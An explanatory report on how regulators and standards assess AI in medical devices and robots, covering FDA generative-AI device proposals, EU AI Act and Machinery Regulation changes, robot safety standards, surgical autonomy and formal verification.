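The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that if a slightly more directive answer brought much heavier requirements, companies might design products to avoid those requirements instead of reducing the risk.

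The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It wants the FDA to trace how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. That seems a better test than who uses the software, provided the maker shows that the review catches mistakes. A tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment, for example, poses a different risk from one that changes her medication today. The opioid chatbot would rank as high-risk under either test, because patients use it and no one reviews its answer before they take a tablet.

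Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a *competency assessment* for generative devices, similar to the way doctors are assessed. Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, without being tested on every patient they might meet. The assessment of a device would begin with *benchmarking*, which uses standard sets of questions and simulated cases, and continue with *clinical confirmation* under realistic conditions. The maker would test the finished product, including its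 instructions, safeguards and screen, because a device can perform poorly even if its language model is good.

The ten proposed benchmark elements fall into four groups, as Innolitics sets out:

| Group | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended role, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, and communicating clearly |
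| Generalisability | Consistent answers when users reword a question, and similar performance across dialects, literacy levels and patient groups |
| Agentic devices only | Planning safely, noticing when a software tool fails, and asking a human before an irreversible step |

In a test of the opioid chatbot, a simulated patient might mention in her third message that she can hardly stay awake. Testers would count how many more messages pass before the chatbot tells her to get emergency help. They would also mark it down for sending every drowsy patient to hospital.

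Published tests have known weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions during training, many models may already score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. The FDA therefore wants graders who are independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. It would apply the same condition to a language model used as a grader.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour: a test on past patients' records, *shadow deployment*, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, or a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. This can show what a chatbot would have told real patients, but not whether they would have followed the advice or how they would have fared.

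When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. The law firm WSGR notes another possible comparison, the care a patient would get without the device. If no care is available, as may happen at night, a chatbot that does worse than a surgeon could still help patients. But a maker could use this comparison to excuse a mediocre product, so the instructions would have to limit the chatbot to situations where patients would otherwise get no advice.

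The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. Instead, the Chamber asks for tests of each intended task. Employers can learn something about a new doctor from examination results because medicine has long experience of how people who pass go on to practise. No comparable record links a language model's scores to its behaviour on a ward, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter its answers. Benchmarks can show that a device fails at something important, but a high score is weaker evidence that it will cope with cases outside the test.

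Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and doubts the new terms will make matters clearer. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should write the design requirements that would determine passing scores. Without those requirements, a company could run all ten kinds of test and still have no principled reason to accept 95% on one of them instead of requiring 99%.

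### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Makers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after updates, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in patients or data that might degrade performance.

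Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. It reasons that a study before sale covers one version of a product in one population, while monitoring continues as the product changes and can reveal failures nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, who would save money before launch. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted by MedTech Dive, also welcomes the focus on monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose.

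The rarer the errors are, the less monitoring can replace. Suppose the opioid chatbot holds 20,000 conversations a day and clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations each month. If an update makes 1 answer in 100 dangerous, the reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer that month, but by then about 6,000 patients may have received one. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, about 60 patients a month receive dangerous advice, and the reviewers have only a 3% chance of seeing any of it. They would need to read 30,000 conversations a month to reach 95%.

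Software could screen every conversation, and the FDA asks about such "supervisory agents", but someone would first have to measure what they miss. The exchange therefore looks most reasonable for errors that are easy to see and reverse. For rare, fatal errors, it would mean doing part of the testing on patients.

Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She thinks the monitoring proposals may also need new legal powers. A pilot called TEMPO already goes further for some digital health products. According to MedTech Dive, participating companies are exempt from pre-sale authorisation while they collect real-world data, and one offers behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

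Stakeholders have disagreed about the FDA's powers since before the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the industry group AdvaMed considered the existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. The American Hospital Association, commenting on AI devices generally, wrote that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to 24x7, a magazine about hospital equipment.

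### Confidential files on foundation models

The chatbot's maker may rent its language model from another company, know little about the training data, and have no control over updates. If the model's developer installs a new version, the chatbot can behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA wants to know how makers should detect and assess such changes. A maker's contract could require the developer to keep an old version available and announce changes, and the maker could rerun its safety tests every night to catch any that go unannounced.

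The FDA proposes a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File* for information about the model itself. The developer would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its safeguards, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

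A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. Developers may not take part, since the FDA recognises that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that earns little from medicine might decline unless device makers start choosing models partly by whether a file exists.

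Formal rules may be some way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. The agency can decide individual cases faster. It authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had provided for them.

### Two laws in the European Union

AI medical devices in the EU fall under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, and many will also fall under the AI Act. The device regulation classifies products by risk. Makers of most products in the lowest class can declare compliance themselves. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in a higher class, where a notified body must examine the maker's quality system and evidence.

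That requirement also matters under the AI Act, which classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside check under the device regulation. The learned pump would therefore be high-risk. Its maker would not need two separate assessments, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its examination under device law.

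| Article of the AI Act | What it requires of a high-risk system, in outline |
|---|---|
| 8 | Compliance with the articles below; the maker may combine the paperwork with that for other product laws |
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life, covering fundamental rights as well as health and safety |
| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and checks for bias |
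| 11 | Technical documentation before sale |
| 12 and 13 | Automatic logs, and instructions for the organisation using the system |
| 14 | Effective human oversight |
| 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

EU medical device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The AI Act is more explicit about training data, bias and logs. Neither law sets a general maximum error rate, so the manufacturer and the notified body still have to decide how accurate a particular device, such as a pump, must be.

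The Act also has a counterpart to the US change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so the Act does not require a new assessment for them. The maker must still follow the device regulation's rules on changes.

### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products were due to apply from August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a maker who launches the pump in early 2028 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the rules for years.

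Lawmakers also had to decide whether medical devices should stay under both laws. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of device law, the European Commission had proposed moving them to the section of the AI Act whose products are exempt from most of its direct requirements. The July amendment did not move them. To reduce duplication, it gave the Commission only the narrower power mentioned earlier, to limit requirements where a product law is equally protective. The Commission's deadline of August 2027 leaves makers a year to adjust.

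Once the Commission has listed a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards listed for medical devices include the European versions of ISO 14971 on risk management and ISO 13485 on quality management. Both apply to the pump, but neither explains how to test a neural network. The 2026 guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning provides some of the missing detail, but it does not itself create a presumption of compliance.

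Standards for the AI Act are much less advanced. None was available for manufacturers to use in November 2025, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay that month. The first draft to reach public consultation, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so in October 2025. At the time of the proposal, the European standards bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission lists it.

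MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, has argued that the two laws duplicate each other and that notified bodies lack the capacity for more work. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the wider package of amendments for weakening people's protection. The industry is right that describing the same risk analysis twice makes nobody safer, but its case for removing the AI Act's requirements altogether is weaker. A rule on representative data addresses failures that a general duty to make safe devices can easily miss, such as a pump whose training records include no kidney patients. Because of the delay, notified bodies have to find such gaps under device law alone until August 2028.

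### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under device rules based on older EU directives. These rules put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can certify it themselves, but the MHRA plans to move some of it to higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale.

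The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test ways of producing evidence for AI devices before rules are final. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. The British rules may be less demanding as written, but a manufacturer that also sells in the US or EU would gain little from this, because the same product has to satisfy the FDA or an EU notified body.

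### Recalls and injuries after authorisation

A *recall* corrects or removes a product that breaks the rules or may be dangerous, with actions ranging from a software patch to taking a machine out of use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study by Branden Lee and colleagues, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more frequent among devices without reported clinical validation.

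The early timing is a reason for concern, but 43% is the share of recalls that came early, not the share of devices recalled early. Many of the 950 devices were also too new to have had recalls in their fifth or tenth year, so early recalls make up a larger share of the total now than they eventually will. The link with missing validation does not prove that trials would have prevented the recalls, since devices with and without trials differ in other ways. When a company recalls a scanner that contains AI, the fault may also lie in a part unrelated to the AI.

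*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the 2025 study of FDA decision summaries discussed earlier, also examined adverse events reported after the devices went on sale. Among 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023, it found 489 reported events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A report does not establish that the device caused the harm, let alone that its AI did.

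The true number could be higher or lower. If a network misses a tumour, the patient may learn of it two years later and never suspect the software. A nurse who accepts a slightly excessive dose may attribute the patient's slow breathing to the operation. The reports also can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because the FDA does not collect the number of times each device is used, so thirty injuries could have occurred in a thousand uses or a million.

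A more recent case shows how hard such reports are to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters examined TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. After that, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, including at least ten injuries. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries. More surgeons may have used the system after 2021, and publicity can prompt reports. To separate these explanations, investigators would need the number of operations, the software version used in each, and logs comparing the instrument's position on the screen with its real position.

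Hospitals could collect such data, but whose job that is remains unsettled. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's discussion paper gives makers the main responsibility for monitoring generative devices, with possible roles for hospitals, clinicians and insurers. Owens expects vendors to keep their products working but says this is "not always happening" in her experience. Large academic hospitals like hers test AI tools themselves. A small hospital without data specialists has to rely on the maker to notice a decline in performance, and the maker may never see what happened to the hospital's patients.

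## What regulators and standards expect of robots

The packing arm's maker can usually sell it without outside approval. In the EU, makers assess most machines themselves and declare that they comply with the law. In the US, no agency authorises industrial robots before sale, and workplace law makes employers responsible for using them safely. Technical standards therefore take the place of much of the review that the FDA and notified bodies carry out for the infusion pump. Surgical robots are an exception because they count as medical devices.

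### Safety functions for industrial robots

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition was the first revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the application, meaning the arm together with its gripper, load, bench and fences. The distinction matters because an arm that is safe packing cardboard boxes can be dangerous holding a knife. For the same reason, the new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots.

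The evidence starts with a risk assessment of every task, including cleaning and clearing jams, when people often reach past the guards. The assessment determines which safety functions the arm needs, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. Each function must reach a *performance level* from a to e, which ISO 13849 defines mainly by the rate of dangerous failures. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same band as SIL 2. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for almost every function, while the 2025 edition sets a level for each one.

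To support a claim of level d, the arm's maker would keep circuit diagrams, failure data for the parts, and results of tests in which engineers disconnect one of two channels and confirm that the arm still stops. The company that installs the arm would measure its stopping time and distance with the heaviest load.

This kind of evidence suits the laser scanner better than the camera. The camera may miss 1 person in 1,000, and workers approach five times an hour. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is 0.005 per hour, which is 5,000 times the upper limit for level d. This rate could be acceptable in the arm's assurance case only because the scanner had already slowed the arm. The company could therefore claim level d for the slowing function and for the camera's electronics, but not for the network's ability to recognise people.

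### How hard a robot may hit someone

A robot that works without fences may touch people, so engineers also need limits on contact. ISO/TS 15066, which is also the source of the walking speed assumed for the hospital cart, set such limits in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took over its material on collaborative work. The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile, so about three in four volunteers had felt pain at or below that pressure. Pain normally starts well before injury, so the limits are cautious for healthy adults, but they are weaker evidence of what is safe for frail people, whom the study did not include.

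For the chest, the specification allows a force of 140 newtons if the robot traps a person and twice that for a brief blow. Engineers can convert the force into a speed by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μ·k)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part:

μ = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_body)

The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the arm's moving parts and load have an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is about 10.9 kilograms and the arm may hit a chest at up to 0.54 metres per second. A hand is much lighter and can move out of the way, so the same arm may hit it at up to 1.35 metres per second. At its full speed of 1.5 metres per second, the arm would exceed both limits. The specification does not allow the arm to hit the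 face or skull at any speed, so the company has to prevent this through the layout of the bench or the path of the arm.

Before using the arm, the company would check the calculation by driving the arm into a padded force sensor wherever contact is likely. A speed limit works whether or not the network recognises anyone, but it means the arm packs fewer boxes.

### Care robots

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including those that help people move. It lists hazards such as collisions, instability and loss of power, and says how to check the protection against each one, for example by inspection, measurement, practical tests or examination of the software. A robot that helps care-home residents walk to the bathroom cannot keep its distance from them, because it has to hold them up. Testing its stability could mean loading its handles until it nearly tips, on both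 carpet and wet tiles.

The standard also treats a wrong autonomous decision as a hazard. Makers can reduce how often such decisions happen or limit the harm they cause. After the resident's fall, the investigator proposed keeping the robot still until its handles carry enough weight. That rule would limit the harm without making wrong decisions rarer, because the network could still misjudge whether she is standing. The standard does not set a maximum rate of wrong decisions, so the maker has to justify one.

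ISO 13482 excludes robots that are medical devices. Two similar robots that help people walk can therefore face different rules if one maker markets its robot as a household aid and the other claims its robot treats a disability.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power is the standard emergency response for most machines, but it can make a robot that balances on two legs fall over. A worker who presses the stop button because the robot is too close could bring it down on herself. The top of a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall that topples from standing hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than ten times the speed at which the packing arm may hit a chest.

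Under safety standards, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A two-legged robot could make a category 1 stop by kneeling first. If kneeling takes two seconds, the motors, balance sensors and computer must all keep working for those two seconds, even if one of them caused the stop. The balance controller therefore becomes part of a safety function and needs its own performance level.

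ISO has begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. One possible way to stop such a robot from falling on someone is to keep people further away than it can fall, but that would rule out much of the close work that two-legged robots are meant to do. Another is to show that the robot can reliably kneel instead of falling. This is particularly hard when the balance controller is a neural network, as it is in many walking robots.

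### AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers the use of AI in safety functions. It first classifies the AI by what it does in relation to the safety function. The table applies these categories to the packing arm.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety function | The camera network that stops the arm for people |
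| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no such decisions | A network that reports wear in the brakes |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool that writes or checks code for the stop function |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it | A network that plans movements closer to workers, so the stop function has to act more often |
| D | Works outside it and cannot affect it | A separate network that reads labels on boxes |

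The report then sorts AI technology into the three classes that the draft of IEC 61508 now uses. Engineers can assure class I technology with existing safety standards and class II technology with additional methods, but they know of no adequate methods for class III. A short decision tree that a person can read might belong in class I. The arm's camera is at usage level A1 and probably in class II at best, because its task has no complete specification.

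For harder cases, the report describes guarded designs, like those discussed earlier, that can take the network out of the safety function. If the scanner and an ordinary speed limit protect people by themselves, the network that plans the arm's movements may need only level C or D.

The technical report offers information but sets no requirements, so a maker cannot claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples, but approval would still depend heavily on which class an assessor puts the camera in. Class II would require more evidence, and class III would leave the assessor with no accepted way to approve it.

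### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. The new law deals explicitly with software and what it calls "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning.

A control system with such behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space. Makers must be able to correct the machine at any time, and software-based safety systems must keep records of their safety-related decisions for a year, twice the AI Act's general minimum of six months for logs. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators what it will do and why.

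Annex I of the law lists the machines that may need an outside check. The British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that products in Part A always need one. Makers can assess products in Part B themselves if they follow a harmonised standard that covers the safety requirements. Part A includes self-evolving safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with these components built in.

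The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers the arm's camera. If the term covers any behaviour that comes from training, a notified body has to examine the camera. If it covers only behaviour that keeps changing after sale, a network with frozen weights is outside Part A. Part B includes devices that detect people, so it could still apply if the maker sold the camera separately. A maker that built the same frozen network into its own arm might avoid both parts, although the danger to workers would be the same.

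### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

A machine with a learned safety component was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, whose products are exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

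The amendment also narrowed the definition of a *safety component*. It excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger people, whatever the maker intended it for. The arm's camera clearly qualifies, while a network that chooses which box to pack first probably does not. The network that plans the arm's movements is harder to classify, because its failure is dangerous only if the scanner and speed limit cannot contain it. A maker could therefore argue that a network guarded in this way is not a safety component. That seems reasonable if there is good evidence that the guards work, and accepting the argument would encourage safer designs.

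The British department notes that AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine also appears in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If the arm with its built-in, frozen network is in neither part of that annex, the new AI requirements would not apply to it either. The department expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present.

The main argument for the change is that one set of rules is simpler than two. EUROGIP says makers should not have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The British department expects one set of tests and documents to be enough. The change may save less work than this suggests, because the AI Act already allowed makers of regulated products to combine the assessments and paperwork. But rules written only for machinery could be clearer. For example, a machinery rule on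 data could specify postures, clothing and lighting, which a rule that also covers recruitment software cannot.

The main argument against it is that the AI requirements are due about eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027. EUROGIP stresses that the regulation's general safety requirements, including those on self-evolving behaviour, apply throughout this period. But a maker would not yet have a specific duty to use representative data. Such a duty might have exposed a lack of pictures of workers in grey overalls.

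The AI Act's own rules for high-risk products now start on the same date, so this gap would exist even if machinery had not been moved. But the move makes the later protection depend on a text that the Commission has yet to write. The European Parliament or the Council can block that text, and the AI Act's direct requirements do not return if it is late. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but it can leave out requirements it considers already covered by the Machinery Regulation.

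Employers also no longer have a duty under the AI Act to tell workers about AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine, and the Commission does not have to reproduce that duty. General workplace law still requires employers to inform workers about risks, but the packing company would have no specific duty under the AI Act to tell workers that a neural network decides when the arm stops.

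Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act. Those standards are unfinished too, so they are of little practical help so far.

### Levels of autonomy in surgery

With most surgical robots, a surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms copy her hand movements. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that surgeons remain in control of operations in hospitals. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for describing how much a surgical robot does by itself:

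| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's every movement |
| 1, assistance | Guides or restricts the surgeon's movements, for example by keeping a tool away from a nerve |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes ways to do a task, and performs the one the surgeon selects |
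| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a surgeon's supervision |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a human |

In a 2024 review, Audrey Lee and colleagues placed 42 of 49 surgical robots with FDA authorisation at level 1 and none above level 3.

The levels of autonomy describe who makes decisions, not how dangerous a mistake would be. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of the Maestro system, which recognises surgical instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred in the picture. If it follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon briefly loses her view, whereas a robot that cut tissue at the same level of autonomy could sever an artery.

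Agler lists several risks that autonomy can add. The robot may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it, fail to adapt to a patient's unusual anatomy, or leave the surgeon less aware of what is happening. A surgeon may also defer to the robot's errors or reject its correct decisions. The first risk limits how much supervision can help, as it did with the packing arm. If someone takes one second to interrupt a tool moving at 20 millimetres per second, it travels 2 centimetres, which is far too much near a blood vessel.

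To reduce such risks, Agler suggests laboratory tests, animal and clinical studies, precision checks, algorithm validation, and tests of how people use the device. She also warns that adding autonomy can move a device from the moderate-risk class to the high-risk class, which requires premarket approval.

### The FDA's draft guidance and the objections

In September 2026, the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what makers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists its main topics:

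- the stability of the system and its *latency*, the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's;
- control of the position and motion of the instruments;
- the surgeon's view of the operation;
- software, wireless technology and cybersecurity;
- sterilisation;
- clinical data;
- labelling and training.

Much of this evidence concerns whether the robot accurately follows the surgeon's commands. Engineers can measure this precisely by moving the controls along a known path, recording the movement of the instrument's tip, and reporting the largest error and the longest delay. A robot that chooses its own path also needs evidence that its choice is right for the patient, which these measurements can't provide.

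The draft leaves that problem for later. It covers systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from an insurer of device makers. The draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

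Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to change its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that they want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation. Targeted News Service reports that AdvaMed, the industry association, wants the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, and that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association also wants a more risk-based approach, with clearer expectations on cybersecurity and training.

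A risk-based approach makes sense where robots differ greatly. A robot that only holds a camera should not need the same animal studies as one that cuts and stitches. The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements seems weaker, at least for networked robots, because an attacker who takes control of an instrument could injure the patient directly. Simulation could replace some animal tests, but not those involving kinds of bleeding that the simulator does not model.

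### The December 2026 workshop

On 2 and 3 December, the FDA held a public workshop on the robots that the draft excludes. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited makers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience with robots designed to interact with patients. Medmarc lists terminology, technical questions, benefits and risks, and future policy among the planned topics. The inclusion of terminology suggests that this work is at an early stage, because the agency can hardly set different evidence requirements for different kinds of autonomy until it has defined those kinds.

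RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, and that their autonomous abilities have been "accelerated by developments in multiple fields". The workshop did not change any requirements.

Remote operation and autonomy raise different safety problems. A remote surgeon still makes the decisions, but she depends on the connection. If the picture reaches her 0.2 seconds late, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second is 4 millimetres ahead of where she sees it. If the connection fails completely, the robot has to do something safe without her, such as hold still or withdraw the instrument, so even a remotely operated robot needs some autonomy. Holding still may be unsafe if the patient is bleeding.

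Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. Such robots could help patients who live far from a specialist, but a stroke leaves little time for a human to correct a robot's mistake.

### The gallbladder experiment

The best-known recent demonstration of surgical autonomy came from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University in July 2025. Their robot completed a sequence of 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders from dead pigs, without human intervention. The tasks included identifying the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, placing clips on them and cutting between the clips. RAi UK slightly overstates this when it describes the robot as removing gallbladders, because the sequence is only one phase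 of the operation. A surgeon also has to separate the gallbladder from the liver.

The robot learned from recordings of people performing the same tasks on other pig organs. Its software has two networks. The first turns camera images into a short instruction in words, such as to grip the gallbladder or move a tool to the left. The second turns the instruction and the images into movements. If a clip lands in the wrong place, the first network can issue a correction.

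This design makes the robot easier to supervise, since a surgeon can read each instruction and replace it with her own. Unlike the written reasoning of many language models, the instruction influences what happens next, because the second network receives it as an input. But the instruction does not show why the first network chose it, and the second network may carry it out badly.

Eight successes are also too few to show that failures are rare. With no failures in eight operations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Tasks on the same organ are not independent, so the 136 tasks can't be counted as separate trials to lower that limit. Even if they could, the limit would be about 2% per task, and at that rate about three in ten operations would have at least one failure among their 17 tasks. Human surgeons injure the bile duct in about 3 of every 1,000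 gallbladder removals. To show with the same confidence that a robot does no worse, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury.

More runs on dead organs would not settle the matter either, because a dead pig's gallbladder does not bleed when the robot cuts the wrong vessel or move with breathing. Patients who need the operation often have inflamed or scarred tissue that hides the duct, and surgeons are most likely to cut the wrong structure in these cases. The robot still coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added dye that looked like blood. This is evidence that it tolerates changes in the image, but unlike real bleeding, dye does not keep flowing or lower a patient's blood pressure.

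The robot also took longer than a surgeon. In a living patient, a longer operation means more time under anaesthetic, so a trial would have to measure operating time as well as injuries and how often a surgeon had to take over. Trials on live animals would come first, with a surgeon ready to intervene and a tested way for the robot to hand over control partway through clipping a vessel.

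## Where formal methods fit among the other assurance tools

Before a robot like the one from Johns Hopkins could operate on living patients, its makers would need several kinds of evidence. They might prove that its software never commands a cut until it has recorded a clip on each side of the intended cut. The robot could still clip and cut the main bile duct, in the proven order, if its network mistook that duct for the smaller one that surgeons are supposed to cut. The makers would have to test the network to find that error and run a trial to learn whether patients benefit. The table compares five tools by the claim each can support.

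| Tool | Claim it can support | Example for the surgical robot | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every behaviour of a model meets a specification | No cut before both clips are recorded | The model matches the robot, and the specification covers the danger |
| Statistical test | The failure rate is below a limit under stated conditions | The network picks the wrong duct in under 1% of cases | The test cases resemble future patients |
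| Clinical trial | Patients do better, or no worse, than with usual care | No more bile duct injuries than with surgeons | Later patients and software versions resemble those in the trial |
| Runtime monitor | The system stays within a limit during use | The tool stops at a boundary around an artery | The sensors and the fallback work |
| Process audit | The developers worked carefully | Someone reviewed every requirement | Careful work leads to a safe product |

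The tools can also strengthen one another. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers already have strong grounds to believe that the software has no dangerous faults, n hours of testing without a failure can support a claim about roughly the next 10n hours, not just the next n. If proofs and reviews supplied those grounds for the pump's volume limit, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support a claim about roughly 100,000 hours of use, or about 11 pumps running for a year. That year's record could then support a claim about more pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to learned components, because nobody understands them well enough to be that confident before testing.

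### How much credit the rules give to proofs

Aviation has the clearest rules. Airliner software has to meet the DO-178C standard, and since 2011 its supplement DO-333 has let companies replace some tests with formal verification. According to NASA, companies no longer have to justify using proofs as an alternative method.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus used proofs for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers prove that each small function fulfils its contract, and these proofs replace tests of individual functions. Airbus still tests the functions' timing, how they work together and how they interact with the hardware. It also checks that the compiler, which translates the code for the aircraft's computer, preserves what the engineers proved.

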